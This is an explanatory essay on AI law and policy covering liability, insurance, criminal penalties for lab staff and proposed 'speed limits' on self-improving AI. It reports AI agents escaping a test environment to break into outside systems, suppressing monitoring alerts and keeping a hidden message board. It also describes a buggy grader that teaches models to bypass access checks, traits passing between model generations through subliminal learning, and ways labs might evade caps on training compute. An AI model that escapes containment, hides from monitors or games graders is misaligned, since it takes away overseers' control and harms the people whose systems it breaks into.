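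Some plaintiffs might still obtain punitive damages under the present rules. Ramakrishnan thinks a laboratory would risk them if it defended the release of a dangerous model by saying it had no way to reduce the danger. In the Hugging Face case, a plaintiff could try to show that OpenAI's staff were reckless to let the evaluation continue after an alert. But any award would depend on how badly OpenAI behaved, not on the size of a hypothetical catastrophe, and would probably be a small multiple of the repair costs.

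Weil does not expect judges to make the change on their own. Two much better-known scholars, Mitchell Polinsky and Steven Shavell, argued decades ago that punitive damages should make up for the cases in which the injurer escapes liability, but courts did not adopt the idea. A legislature could abolish the recklessness requirement and announce the new rule in advance, which would help with the constitutional objection that companies need fair notice. It would also have to change the law on fatal accidents. In almost every state, damages for a death exclude the value of the life to the person who lost it, so a court that applied the rules literally would set damages for a quick and painless human extinction at zero.

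But Weil told AXRP that legislatures almost never make it easier to sue. Their reforms usually limit liability, and some of the state legislators he spoke to were afraid of opposing the technology industry. He was more hopeful about a time when politicians are considering a ban on advanced training, because making companies pay for risk would then look moderate. The autumn 2026 lawsuits seeking to freeze frontier development bring that time closer, though in court rather than in a legislature. Weil was still presenting the proposal in February 2026, according to Harvard College (2026). Even the ARCH Act, which many laboratories would consider harsh, applies only after a catastrophe.

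### What compulsory insurance could add

Weil would also require laboratories to buy liability insurance before training or releasing an advanced system. A regulator would estimate the worst harm the system could do and set the amount of cover accordingly. The laboratory could go ahead only if an insurer would sell it that cover at a price it could afford. The requirement is meant for laboratories whose leaders don't believe in the risk. They would not fear damages they never expect to pay, but they would have to convince an insurer, which would lose money if it underestimated the risk.

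Insurance works best for losses that are frequent, moderate in size and mostly independent of one another. Break-ins by escaped AI agents might eventually fit this description. If the industry caused 20 a year at an average of $2 million each, insurers would need to collect about $40 million a year in premiums, plus their costs, and they could adjust premiums as claims came in. They could also charge less to a laboratory that monitors every training run.

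A catastrophe has none of these properties. For $10 billion of cover against one, a fair price is $10,000 if the chance is 1 in a million, but $100 million if it is 1 in 100. The insurer has no past claims to help it judge which is closer, and one mistake could ruin it. A flaw in a widely used model could also injure thousands of customers on the same day, so the insurer could not spread its risk over many unrelated accidents as it usually does.

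In 2024, Weil put the largest available policies at around $10 billion. American regulators value a life at about $10 million, so a policy of that size would cover about 1,000 deaths. An insurer has no financial reason to care about the difference between 1,000 deaths and a million, because it pays $10 billion either way. Compulsory insurance therefore raises the amount of harm that damages can deter, but doesn't remove the limit. Weil suggests starting with a low limit and letting a company show that it can buy more cover. Any risk above the limit would count towards punitive damages.

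Many insurers are moving away from AI. CSIS's *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (2026) cites an April report that state insurance commissioners had approved more than 80% of insurers' requests to exclude AI-related damage from corporate policies. Institute for Law & AI's *Insuring emerging risks* (2024) had expected cover for AI agents to become a growth opportunity, and some specialist start-ups do sell it. If Congress made insurance compulsory while few companies offered it, insurers could in effect ban training by declining to cover it, even though nobody had voted for a ban.

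It is also uncertain whether insurers would make their clients safer. *Why Liability and Insurance Won’t Save AI* (Schwarcz and Wolff, 2025) calls insurance against cyberattacks a discouraging precedent. Tech Policy Press' *Why Insurers May Unwittingly Become AI Safety Champions* gives a more favourable account of the same history. In the 2010s, insurers grew nervous because they could not assess the risk of cyberattacks, and safety measures such as multi-factor authentication (a second proof of identity besides the password) became standard.

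Both readings could be right. Insurers can require a simple measure that they know works, which for AI agents might be a monitor on every run or a sandbox without internet access. They can do less where nobody knows what works. An employee of an AI insurance start-up also suggests, in a post for the Institute for Law & AI, that an insurer may find it cheaper to pay lawyers to limit a client's liability than to pay engineers to prevent the accident.

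Insurance also depends on liability, because a company that owes its victims nothing has nothing to insure. The Institute for Law & AI's *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group* (2025) therefore argues that insurance alone will probably not make AI companies bear the costs they cause. But more liability means more insurance to pay for. Geistfeld, in *Insurability and Liability for AI-Caused Harms*, points out that many accident victims already have their own cover, such as health insurance. Strict liability would add a second layer of cover for the same injuries, and customers would pay for it through higher prices. This is a good objection to strict liability for ordinary injuries, but it has less force for catastrophes, which would exceed most victims' own insurance as well.

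### Making rivals pay the remainder

Friedman proposes another way to raise the limit, which he calls shared residual liability. If one frontier laboratory causes a catastrophe and can't pay for all of it, the other frontier laboratories would have to cover the rest. American states already have a similar arrangement for insurance, in which associations of insurers pay the claims of a member that fails.

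Suppose, using invented numbers, that Laboratory A causes $300 billion of damage and has $50 billion. Its three rivals pay the remaining $250 billion in proportion to how risky each is. If the law sets their shares at 40%, 35% and 25%, they pay $100 billion, $87.5 billion and $62.5 billion. Friedman would set the shares with a formula that includes computing power and revenue from AI, much as the agency that insures American bank deposits sets banks' contributions.

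Victims would recover more, but Friedman mainly hopes that the rivals would watch one another. A laboratory that slows down to improve its safeguards risks falling behind its rivals. If it also had to pay for their accidents, it would benefit from helping to prevent them, perhaps by sharing a safety technique it would otherwise keep secret. Large American law firms, which also compete with each other, have set up mutual insurance companies to cover claims against their members.

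The shares need a better measure of risk than computing power and revenue, which Friedman suggests but which mostly measure size. A laboratory would pay no less after doubling its monitoring staff, but it would pay less if its revenue fell, however careless it was. Rivals would also need to see inside each other's training runs, which laboratories guard closely. OpenAI took about a week after the intrusion at Hugging Face to find out that its own agents were responsible, and a competitor could hardly have found out sooner.

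The amount of money this can raise is also limited. In a comment below *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk*, Weil estimates that joint and several liability would increase the largest harm that could be paid for by less than a factor of ten. The same is probably true of Friedman's plan, since there are only a handful of frontier laboratories. A fund of $500 billion would cover about 3% of the cost of another COVID-19, and collecting it could bankrupt several careful companies along with the one that caused the harm.

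### Ramakrishnan's case for regulation beforehand

Ramakrishnan prefers negligence to the other liability rules but concludes that none of them is enough. One reason is insolvency, and the other is that liability can discourage a laboratory from finding out how dangerous its work is.

Suppose a laboratory is considering a $1 million study of whether its agents could attack a power grid. If the study finds that they could, and an agent later does, the victims can use the study to show that the model was capable of the attack and that the laboratory knew. Showing that it knew may expose the laboratory to punitive damages. A laboratory that skips the study avoids both problems, but can't cite the study as proof of its care. Makers of toxic chemicals have faced the same choice about whether to study a danger.

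Strict liability makes the laboratory's knowledge less important, but Ramakrishnan thinks it solves only part of the problem. Juries would still tend to award higher damages against a company that knew of the danger. Evidence of what caused the harm would matter even more to victims, because they would have little else to prove.

Liability can give a laboratory a reason to choose a riskier form of release if that form leaves less evidence. A laboratory can sell access to a model on its own servers, where it keeps records of use, or publish the weights for anyone to download. If a criminal uses the published version in a cyberattack, the victims may be unable to prove which model he used. Under negligence, a jury can at least consider the decision to publish when judging whether the laboratory was careless. A similar incentive could discourage laboratories from keeping detailed logs of what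 each agent does in an automated training loop, since logs that help detect an agent's escape can also be used as evidence in a lawsuit over it.

The problem exists in other industries, but Ramakrishnan considers it worse in AI. Regulators can require car and chemical companies to test their products and report the results. Frontier AI has no comparable system, and most of the people and information needed to understand the risks are inside the laboratories. Some of the worst risks, such as AI systems evading human control, are also the least understood. Society depends on the laboratories to investigate these risks, but liability gives them a reason to avoid doing so.

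OpenAI's behaviour in 2026 gives this argument some support. The company let outside investigators read its agents' transcripts, which it might not have done if fear of lawsuits had been its only concern. But it did not let them examine its safeguards, and it did not make most of its losses of control public. California and a nonprofit sued it over the break-in despite its cooperation, so a laboratory that has a similar accident next year may disclose less.

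Weil's punitive damages could make this worse. An internal study that put the chance of a catastrophe at 1 in 10,000 would be the best evidence for a $100 billion award. Weil partly guards against this by counting what the laboratory should have known as well as what it did know. But a plaintiff would struggle to show what a study would have found if nobody carried it out.

Ramakrishnan suggests several ways for legislatures to change these incentives. A laboratory that loses a lawsuit could owe extra damages if it had failed to look for the harm, had kept it secret, or had not hired independent experts to investigate risks of that kind. After a catastrophe, a laboratory could face penalties for leaving out a precaution that a comparable laboratory used. In some of these cases he would consider making directors and officers pay personally.

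These changes would increase the penalty for silence, but a larger penalty does little to deter a company that is already bankrupt. Ramakrishnan therefore wants the law to require laboratories to investigate and reduce their risks before anything goes wrong. Independent experts or officials would have the power to check that they do. At a minimum, laboratories would have to disclose their riskiest training, testing and internal use of models. The most demanding version would resemble nuclear safety regulation.

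California has taken a step in this direction with SB 53. The law requires large AI companies to report the risks of their technology and the safeguards against them (Schwarcz and Wolff, 2025, *The Limits of Regulating AI Safety Through Liability and Insurance*).

In September 2024, Ramakrishnan argued in the Wall Street Journal that tort law, the law of civil wrongs such as negligence, was the best way to regulate AI. He thought detailed regulation might be premature because highly dangerous abilities had not yet appeared. He now believes they are appearing.

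### How liability's defenders reply

Weil (2024) argues in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance* that liability should do more than fill gaps until regulation arrives. In his view, it directly addresses the basic problem that laboratories impose risks on people who have no say. A regulator has to know both how large a risk is and what the laboratory should do about it, whereas a court only has to know the size of the risk, because the threat of damages leaves the choice of precautions to the laboratory. Even the laboratories don't yet know how to build a safe system, and Weil doubts that Congress knows better. Regulation may therefore require useless safeguards and omit the ones that matter.

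He does not oppose all regulation. He mainly worries that a court might treat a new safety law as replacing the right to sue, which a legislature can prevent with a clause that preserves that right. He also thinks insurance would improve a licensing system. An official who can only approve or refuse a model has to make one very uncertain judgment. If the official instead sets the required amount of insurance, part of that judgment is left to companies that lose money if they get it wrong.

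Weil's argument is persuasive against rules on how laboratories design their models, but much less so against a duty to run tests, keep logs and show the results to an independent expert, because a regulator can impose that duty without knowing how to make the model safe. This is roughly the minimum that Ramakrishnan asks for. Weil's proposal would also work better with this duty, because a jury can't estimate a 1 in 10,000 chance of catastrophe without the kind of evidence that laboratories now have good reason not to collect.

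## Should individual researchers and executives be punished?

A bankrupt laboratory loses nothing more when damages rise, but the people who ran it can still lose their savings, careers or freedom. In September 2026 members of Congress proposed one bill that would allow up to 20 years in prison for recklessly breaking a ban on certain AI systems, and another that would make it a crime for a laboratory's employees to disable safeguards. Existing law seldom has much effect on researchers and executives, mainly because their employers pay for their mistakes.

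### Who pays for an employee's mistake now

Suppose a researcher forgets to disconnect a sandbox from the internet, and an agent uses the connection to break into the hospital. The hospital can sue her, because doing her job is no defence to negligence. But it has little reason to, because under vicarious liability the laboratory owes the same $2 million and is much better able to pay.

If the hospital sued her anyway, the laboratory would normally pay. California's labour code requires employers to cover losses that employees incur as a direct result of their work. This holds even if the employee followed an unlawful order, unless she believed it was unlawful. Executives usually have similar protection by contract and through insurance that the company buys for its directors and officers.

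To hold an executive liable, a plaintiff generally has to show that the executive took part in the wrong, for example by ordering the monitors turned off. Running a company whose staff were careless is not enough. Florida's claim against Sam Altman over ChatGPT will probably depend on what he personally decided.

Delaware, where many large American companies are incorporated, lets a company cover an officer's losses only if she acted in good faith. The company can't pay her criminal fine if she had reason to believe she was breaking the law, and she must serve any prison sentence herself.

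### Should AI researchers be judged like doctors?

Bryan Choi, a law professor at Ohio State University, thinks the law should focus more on the people who build AI systems. In *Negligence Liability for AI Developers* (2024), he argues that most proposals for governing AI concentrate on the technology, whereas negligence liability depends on whether the people who created and managed a system took enough care. A court can often decide that even when nobody understands the model. It can find out whether a researcher read the test results, for instance, without knowing why the model failed the test.

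The court then needs a standard to judge her by. Courts hold most people to reasonable care, and can decide that a whole industry fell short of it. For doctors and lawyers, they mostly ask whether the defendant did what competent members of the profession do. The profession largely sets this standard, which leaves room for disagreement among experts.

Choi has argued that conventional software development suits a professional standard, because experts disagree about how to do it well. In *AI Malpractice* (2024), however, he favours strict liability for AI while it is still new to society, and a professional standard later for the parts of the work that depend on contested judgement. If AI researchers were treated as professionals, they might not be able to rely on their employer's insurance like ordinary employees, and might need their own malpractice policies, as many doctors do.

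A professional standard seems premature for automated training loops. AI research has no licensing exam and no body that can expel a member, and its customs are the current practices of a handful of laboratories. Three of those laboratories reported break-ins in 2026. If most researchers left monitors off during tests, a professional standard might excuse all of them from liability, which is probably not what people who want to hold researchers responsible intend.

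The ARCH Act, the model state bill on catastrophic harm, could have the opposite effect, because it seems to count managers with day-to-day authority over training as developers. Liability under the bill is strict, and joint and several, so a head of training might owe more than $1 billion for a catastrophe she had taken every precaution to prevent. She could not pay that much, so the victims would gain almost nothing, and she could avoid the risk only by leaving the job. A legislature that adopts the bill should make managers liable only when they are at fault.

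### The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act

Senator Bernie Sanders, an independent from Vermont, and Representative Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat, announced this bill on 3 September and introduced it three weeks later. The announcement from Sanders's office, *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, cites the summer's break-ins as a reason for the bill. It also notes that Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic had each promised to stop or pause development if their safeguards fell behind, and claims that none had taken meaningful steps to keep that promise. This was a little unfair to OpenAI, which had paused some of its training in August.

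The bill would permanently ban artificial superintelligence. *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators* (Stan, 2026) defines this as a system that beats human cognitive performance in most domains or tasks, or one that can plan and carry out the destruction or disempowerment of humanity. An earlier summary by Sanders and Casar, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, used a broader definition that included any system that matched human performance across "a broad range" of tasks, or that someone could easily modify to do so. A prosecutor could have argued that this definition covered models already on sale.

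The bill also covers "superintelligence precursor characteristics", which include the ability to deceive people, to help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, and to modify the system's own functions. Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) reports that systems with these characteristics would be banned too, but Stan describes self-modification only as a warning sign for regulators.

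It is unclear how this applies to an automated training loop. An agent that writes the training code for its successor changes another model's functions, not its own, unless the law treats the two as versions of one system. Casar evidently wants to cover this case, since he said the bill would immediately halt "the capacity for AI to develop new AI instead of humans", according to Orlando Advocate's *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency*. But a laboratory could argue that its AI only works alongside its staff, and so does not develop AI "instead of humans".

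The bill would also pause work on advanced AI systems, which it defines as those trained with at least 10^25 operations, a tenth of the threshold in several other laws. During the pause, according to The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban*, nobody could train, modify or fine-tune such a system, or deploy one that was not yet released. Unless the bill makes an exception, a laboratory that found a dangerous flaw in a model could not retrain the model to fix it.

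The pause would end once a new Department of Artificial Intelligence was fully staffed and had written its safety rules. Companies would then need a charter from the department to build or sell advanced AI. They would have to submit plans before development and get approval before public deployment.

People who recklessly broke certain provisions of the bill could face fines and up to 20 years in prison. In American criminal law, recklessness usually means consciously ignoring a substantial risk, so an executive would not have to know for certain that a training run was illegal. Tom's Guide's *A new bill could ban powerful AI in the US* says that the prison sentences apply to "certain company decisionmakers and unaffiliated individuals". The Standard adds that others could face a ten-year ban from the AI industry. If both are right, a chief executive or a hobbyist working alone could go to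 prison, while an ordinary company researcher could be banned from the industry instead.

A company could lose its authorisation and forfeit assets and intellectual property. It could also face what the sponsors call the "corporate death penalty", which MeriTalk's *Sen. Sanders Introduces Bill to Ban Superintelligent AI* describes as forced dissolution.

Sanders and Casar compare the prison terms to existing penalties for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons. But unlike someone who assembles a nuclear bomb, a laboratory may not know it is building a banned system until it has trained the model and found out what the model can do.

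If the bill had been in force in 2026, OpenAI would almost certainly have broken the pause by training the research model that later attacked Hugging Face. The executives who approved the training could have faced prosecution before any agent escaped. The bill would have added much less liability for the break-in itself, because it is doubtful whether testing a finished model inside the laboratory counts as training or deployment.

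### The Human Control Over AI Act

Representative Ro Khanna, a Democrat whose district includes part of Silicon Valley, has proposed a bill aimed more directly at self-improvement. He had said in mid-September that anyone creating an AI that does illegal things "should either face liability or criminal sanction", according to the Los Angeles Times article *California lawmakers urge criminal penalties, emergency legislation to rein in unchecked AI* (2026). Two weeks later, he gave CNBC a summary of the bill.

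According to Stan (2026), in *'Civilizational extinction risk'*, the bill would ban recursive self-improvement until federal safeguards exist and a new agency approves it. No model could change its own basic goals, or the controls that contain it and shut it down, without human input. The agency would license the training and deployment of models, and independent auditors inside every frontier laboratory would report to it. Khanna said he had based the bill on talks with AI safety nonprofits, including METR.

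IANS's *Congressman Ro Khanna seeks US-China AI treaty* reports that Khanna told NBC that by self-improving AI he means "AI that can train itself", and that nobody can build it yet. Under this definition, the ban would cover only a loop that runs without people. It would not affect the 26% of Anthropic's research that Claude leads under supervision. The final text would have to specify how much supervision is enough, or a laboratory could comply by having one employee give a routine approval each day.

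The bill would create criminal penalties for employees who disable safeguards, kill switches, logging or containment systems, and for those who knowingly deploy an unauthorised system. Deploying a model that destroys civilian populations would become a crime against humanity. Press accounts of the summary give no maximum sentences.

Sina's *美议员提出重磅法案* (2026), a Chinese report based on CNBC's, says that the bill would also introduce a strict liability standard, but doesn't specify which harms it would cover. The standard presumably concerns damages owed by companies, not crimes. Companies would need extensive liability insurance before releasing a model. That requirement would not have applied to OpenAI's research model, which the company never meant to release.

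The criminal offences fit the Hugging Face case badly. OpenAI left off some safeguards to measure what its models could do without them. If that counts as disabling them, the bill would make an ordinary safety test a crime unless the bill exempts approved tests. The on-call staff who let the evaluation continue after an alert on 27 June did not disable any safeguards, although stopping the evaluation might have prevented the break-in. When OpenAI's agents suppressed monitoring alerts, as the company reported in October, no employee would have committed the offence unless someone had told the agents to do it.

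The wording could also catch honest mistakes. In CNBC's summary, which Common Dreams quotes, "knowingly" applies to deploying an unauthorised system but not clearly to disabling a safeguard. In July, OpenAI's security team erased the agents' message board while rebuilding a crashed service, without knowing what the board was. Someone who accidentally wipes a log this way should not have to rely on a prosecutor's good sense to avoid charges. American courts often read a knowledge requirement into criminal laws that don't mention one, but it would be safer for Congress to write it in.

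### Where the two bills stand

Sanders introduced his bill in the Senate as S. 5493 on 23 September, and Casar introduced H.R. 10538 in the House the next day. Both were still in committee in November. Khanna also supports the Sanders-Casar bill but does not seem to have introduced his own yet.

| | Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | Human Control Over AI Act |
|---|---|---|
| Who could face punishment | Company decision-makers, people acting alone, and others in the industry | Employees of AI companies |
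| For what | Breaking the ban or the pause | Disabling safeguards, or knowingly deploying an unauthorised system |
| Maximum for a person | 20 years in prison for some, a ten-year industry ban for others | Not reported |
| Consequences for the company | Dissolution, loss of authorisation, forfeiture | Strict liability (reported), compulsory insurance |
| Stage | In committee in both chambers | Announced in September |

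The Sanders and Casar bill was unlikely to pass in a Republican Congress, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026). House Speaker Mike Johnson said he hoped any safeguards would be voluntary. Democrats have since won both chambers in the November elections, according to Landes in *Congresswoman Calls for AI Superintelligence Ban*. Yassamin Ansari, an original House sponsor of the bill, wants the party to make a pause and a ban on superintelligence its first priority.

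However, neither bill is likely to become law while President Trump is in office. Bills that have not passed lapse when the current Congress ends in January 2027, so the sponsors will have to start again. They would then need his signature or a two-thirds majority in both chambers to override his veto. The Standard notes that one of his executive orders rules out mandatory licensing of new models, which both bills would require in some form. Some AI safety campaigners are also hesitant. The head of the Alliance for Secure AI praised Sanders and Casar but called for "a more measured approach".

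### Lessons from rats, eggs and banks

American food law has punished executives for decades without proof that they knew about a violation. In 1975 the Supreme Court upheld the conviction of John Park, the president of a grocery chain with about 36,000 employees, because rats had got into a warehouse in Baltimore. Park said he had delegated the matter to people he trusted. Under the responsible corporate officer doctrine, prosecutors only had to show that he had the authority to prevent or correct the violation and failed to do so. An officer can defend herself by showing she was powerless to prevent the violation.

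Park's fine was $250, but the doctrine can also lead to prison. In 2016 a federal appeals court upheld three-month sentences for two executives of Quality Egg, a company whose eggs had caused a salmonella outbreak. Prosecutors had not shown that either man knew the eggs were contaminated.

A similar rule for AI would have made it easier to prosecute whoever was in charge of OpenAI's evaluations in July. A prosecutor would have had to prove only that this person could have ordered monitors or stopped the tests, not that she had heard about the June alert. But the doctrine applies only when there has been a violation. Food law prohibits keeping food in filthy conditions, while there is no equally clear federal rule about keeping an AI agent inside its test environment, so Congress would have to write one first.

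Britain took a different approach after the 2008 financial crisis, when regulators had found it hard to hold individual bankers responsible for decisions that passed through many committees. Under the Senior Managers Regime, which has applied to banks since 2016, regulators must approve each senior manager, and a written statement sets out her responsibilities. If the bank breaks a rule in her area, regulators can fine or ban her if they show that she did not take reasonable steps to prevent it. An earlier version would have made the manager prove that she had taken such steps, but Parliament dropped this requirement before it took effect.

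One of the few penalties so far concerned a computer failure. In 2018 the British bank TSB moved its customers' accounts to a new system, and many customers could not use theirs. Regulators fined the bank £48.65 million. They later fined its former chief information officer, Carlos Abarca, £81,620 for not taking reasonable steps to ensure the bank managed its main supplier properly.

Under British law, a senior manager who takes a decision that causes a bank to fail can be imprisoned for up to seven years. Prosecutors must prove that the manager knew of the risk and that her conduct fell far below what anyone could reasonably expect. No one appears to have been convicted of this offence.

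The British regime is the better model for laboratories, since it settles who is responsible before anything goes wrong. The law could require a laboratory to name one executive accountable for the monitoring of each large training run and another for the sandbox. It would also have to ensure that these people had real power, because otherwise a laboratory could name a junior manager while the chief executive made the decisions.

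### What personal punishment adds to a fine

A fine on a company costs its decision-makers only a small part of the total. Suppose skipping a month of safety tests would raise the value of an executive's shares by $10 million, and the company would pay a $5 million fine if regulators found out. If she owns 1% of the company, her share of the fine is $50,000, so she would profit from skipping the tests even if she knew regulators would find out. A prison sentence would fall entirely on her, because she can't share it with other shareholders or insure against it.

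The threat of prison also deters people whose company could not pay the damages it would owe. Shavell made this point about criminal law generally in the 1980s, and it applies to any laboratory that risks causing a catastrophe.

The threat of prison could also help employees who want to refuse an order. A researcher who tells her manager that a run is unsafe is more likely to win the argument if she can add that they could both go to prison for it. Some employees of AI companies have endorsed the Sanders and Casar bill, including Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, a safety researcher at OpenAI, and Swante Scholz, a software engineer at Google DeepMind. But their published statements support a ban on superintelligence and do not mention prison.

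Longer prison sentences would probably add little deterrence. The criminologist Daniel Nagin, in *Deterrence in the Twenty-First Century* (2013), concluded that the likelihood of getting caught deters crime much more than the severity of the punishment. An executive who expects nobody outside the company to learn about a training run would have little more reason to fear a 20-year sentence than a two-year one.

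### How researchers might react

Criminal penalties could easily fall on the wrong people. Logs usually show which researcher started a run or switched off a monitor, but not that an executive had set an impossible deadline or refused to pay for more safety staff. This risk would be particularly high with the offences Khanna proposes, because the person who types the command is often junior. Making it an equally serious offence to order or pressure someone to disable a safeguard would help.

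People who fear prosecution also tend to say less. OpenAI's account of the summer depends partly on what its staff recalled and wrote down about the alerts they saw. If those employees had risked prison, many would have asked for a lawyer before answering questions. The US Constitution lets people, but not companies, refuse to give evidence against themselves. Punishing individuals could therefore leave investigators with fewer willing witnesses than punishing only the laboratory.

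Aviation has a partial solution. American pilots who report their own unintentional violation within ten days can usually avoid a penalty, so that others can learn from the mistake. A similar rule could protect a researcher who reports an escaped agent within a day, unless she released it deliberately or concealed earlier warnings.

The threat of punishment might make some researchers leave the field, and careful people may be the first to go. A laboratory's head of monitoring would be in an especially awkward position, since she would answer for everyone else's accidents but gain little from a faster release. But there is little evidence that many would leave. British banks still find senior managers under a regime that makes them personally accountable, and in a 2020 evaluation by the Prudential Regulation Authority, nearly all the firms surveyed thought the regime had improved behaviour,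 though they had a reason to tell their regulator so. The penalties under that regime are also mostly fines and bans, so it is weak evidence about the effect of 20-year sentences.

Vague offences would make these problems worse. Criminal laws in the United States must give people fair notice of what they prohibit. A researcher can work out whether a training run will exceed 10^25 operations, but she can't know in advance whether the resulting model will surpass people in most domains. It is also hard to tell when a model that helps train its successor counts as recursively self-improving. Criminal penalties are easier to defend for falsifying a log or for breaking a precise rule, such as a ban on training above the limit without a charter.

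### A flaw that is four models old

Self-improvement creates a further difficulty, because the mistake that leads to an accident may have been made long before the model involved existed. Suppose in January a researcher approves an automatic grader with a bug. The grader gives full marks to agents that finish a task by bypassing a password check, so the first model becomes slightly more likely to bypass such checks. This model writes the practice tasks and grades the attempts for the second model. The second does the same for the third, and the third for the fourth.

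In June the head of testing sees the third model bypass an access control in 3 of 2,000 test sessions. She considers this acceptable and approves the model. In September an executive turns off the monitors on some internal runs to save computing power. In October an agent based on the fourth model breaks into the hospital.

The tendency could realistically survive this long. In *Subliminal Learning* (2025), Cloud, Le and colleagues made a model prefer owls and had it produce lists of numbers. A second model trained on those lists also came to prefer owls, although nothing in them referred to animals. The effect appeared only when both models started from the same base model, as successive models at one laboratory often do. Someone checking the practice data between generations might therefore have found nothing wrong.

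To hold the researcher responsible, a court would need to know whether the break-in would have happened without her bug. The laboratory would have to correct the grader, retrain all four models and observe how often the last one broke into outside systems. Suppose it did this and found that the chance of a break-in over a year was 2% with the bug and 1% without it. The probability that the bug caused this particular break-in would then be

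(2% − 1%) / 2% = 50%

The claim would narrowly fail in a civil court, which usually requires a probability above 50%, and a criminal prosecution would fail by a much wider margin because it requires proof beyond reasonable doubt. In practice, few laboratories would pay to retrain four models to settle a lawsuit.

The executive's decision is much easier to assess. Investigators can run the missing monitor on records of the agent's activity and see whether it would have raised an alarm in time. OpenAI made a similar estimate after the Hugging Face break-in. Evidence about who caused an accident therefore tends to be strongest for the last decisions before it.

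To recover its money under vicarious liability, the hospital only has to show that some employee's carelessness caused the break-in, and the missing monitor may be enough to show that. Deciding which of these three people was at fault matters only for personal punishment.

The researcher made an honest mistake and could hardly have foreseen its effect on a model three generations later. Punishing her would mainly make her colleagues reluctant to work on graders. If an AI model had written and approved the grader, as will happen more often, there would be nobody to punish for that step.

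The head of testing is a harder case. Even at a rate as low as 3 in 2,000, a laboratory with 30,000 agents at work would see about 45 such incidents each time every agent completed a session. A jury might find her reckless if she knew this and approved the model anyway, but if she never did the calculation, she was probably only careless.

The executive is the best candidate for punishment. She knew she was removing a safeguard, she had the authority to keep it, and investigators can show what difference it would have made. Khanna's bill would probably apply to her, and so would a rule like the one used against Park. It was her job to make sure someone would notice if a model had a flaw, though she did not create this one.

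A legislature could make such cases easier by requiring a named executive to certify, when each new model is approved, that the laboratory has run the required tests, investigated the warnings and kept the monitors on. She could lose her position for failing to take reasonable steps, and face prosecution if she knew the certificate was false, whether or not anyone was harmed. A court would then not have to trace a flaw back through four generations. If agents had run the tests and written the report, she would also have to show that somebody had checked their work before she signed.

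## Would fixed fines work, as speeding tickets do?

A police officer can write a speeding ticket after comparing two numbers, while a court has to reconstruct months of training to blame someone for a flaw introduced four models earlier. A driver doing 70 where the limit is 60 owes the fine even if the road was empty and she has never had an accident. Some laws and proposals for AI laboratories similarly set a limit or duty in advance and penalize any breach, and the authorities can collect the penalty without proving harm. The legal term for such a fine is a civil penalty; "speeding ticket" is a description of this type of rule, not the name of a bill.

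Speeding tickets work, at least where drivers expect to get one. Wilson and colleagues reviewed 35 studies in *Speed cameras for the prevention of road traffic injuries and deaths* (2010) and found that crashes near cameras fell by 8% to 49%. But everyone agrees on how to measure a car's speed, the driver can read it on her dashboard, and the fine is large enough for most drivers to notice. Probably none of this holds for a laboratory whose AI is improving itself.

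### Amodei's speed limit

The best-known proposal for an AI speed limit comes from Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic. In his September essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), he argued that AI had been advancing drastically faster since the summer because it was helping to build its successors. He thought an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk of something going seriously wrong. Singh reported in *Anthropic CEO Amodei sounds alarm, urges slowdown in AI development* (2026) that Amodei suggested a "speed limit" on recursive self-improvement as a possible part of global talks on AI safety. According to The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI’s speed?*, he took as his example SALT, the Cold War talks in which the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to cap their missiles.

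By the end of November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) had made a speed limit one of five principles for legislation. A laboratory would have to wait before using a significantly more capable frontier model to improve the next one. The wait would be 60 to 90 days, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown*. Anthropic has adopted a shorter version as an experiment. For 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, it will not use the model for research aimed at making future models more capable. It may still use the model for safety and security work, as Parekh (2026) explains in *AI*. Press accounts of the proposal mention no fine for ignoring the wait, so a legislature would have to choose one.

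How much a wait slows a laboratory depends on how fast it would otherwise build models. The table shows how many generations of models a laboratory could build in a year, using invented building times and assuming it does no useful work during the wait.

| Time to build each generation | No wait | 14-day wait | 60-day wait | 90-day wait |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 120 days | 3.0 | 2.7 | 2.0 | 1.7 |
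| 10 days | 36.5 | 15.2 | 5.2 | 3.7 |

The 14-day wait makes little difference to a laboratory that needs four months per generation. If an automated training loop cut the building time to ten days, a 90-day wait would remove nine tenths of the progress. The wait therefore has the most effect in the situation that worries Amodei most. In thezvi's *The Pacing of the Frontier*, a supporter of pacing compares it to not attaching a rocket engine to a car. The real effect would be smaller than the table shows, because staff can keep working with the previous model during the wait.

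Fourteen days seems too short for this purpose. Olle Häggström, a Swedish mathematician who wants the race towards superintelligence to stop, assumes for the sake of argument that six more generations of Claude would take AI to a critical level (Häggström (2026), *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*). Six waits of 14 days would total 84 days, while six waits of 90 days would total almost a year and a half. Anthropic argues that the period may grow, and that even a limited delay keeps a new model from starting on its successor immediately (The Straits Times, *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*).

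### What could a regulator measure?

A waiting period suits a fixed fine fairly well, because it depends on two dates, the end of training and the start of capability research with the model. But a laboratory could dispute both dates and whether the rule applied at all. It could train ten models, each about 2% better than the last, instead of one that is 20% better, and argue that none was "significantly" more capable. It could keep a model in training indefinitely while using it to write code for its successor. It could also describe the research as safety work, which would sometimes be true, since a more accurate grader makes a model both safer and more capable.

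Computing power is easier to measure than capability, and several laws already use it. A regulator could fine any laboratory whose training runs exceeded a yearly allowance. A laboratory could respond by splitting a long run into shorter ones, as in the loop of 300 small rounds that might escape the ARCH Act, or by letting its agents find training methods that need fewer operations. Finding such methods is a large part of self-improvement, so the limit would encourage the activity it was supposed to slow. Amodei concedes that limits on inputs may be "gameable", according to The New Indian Express.

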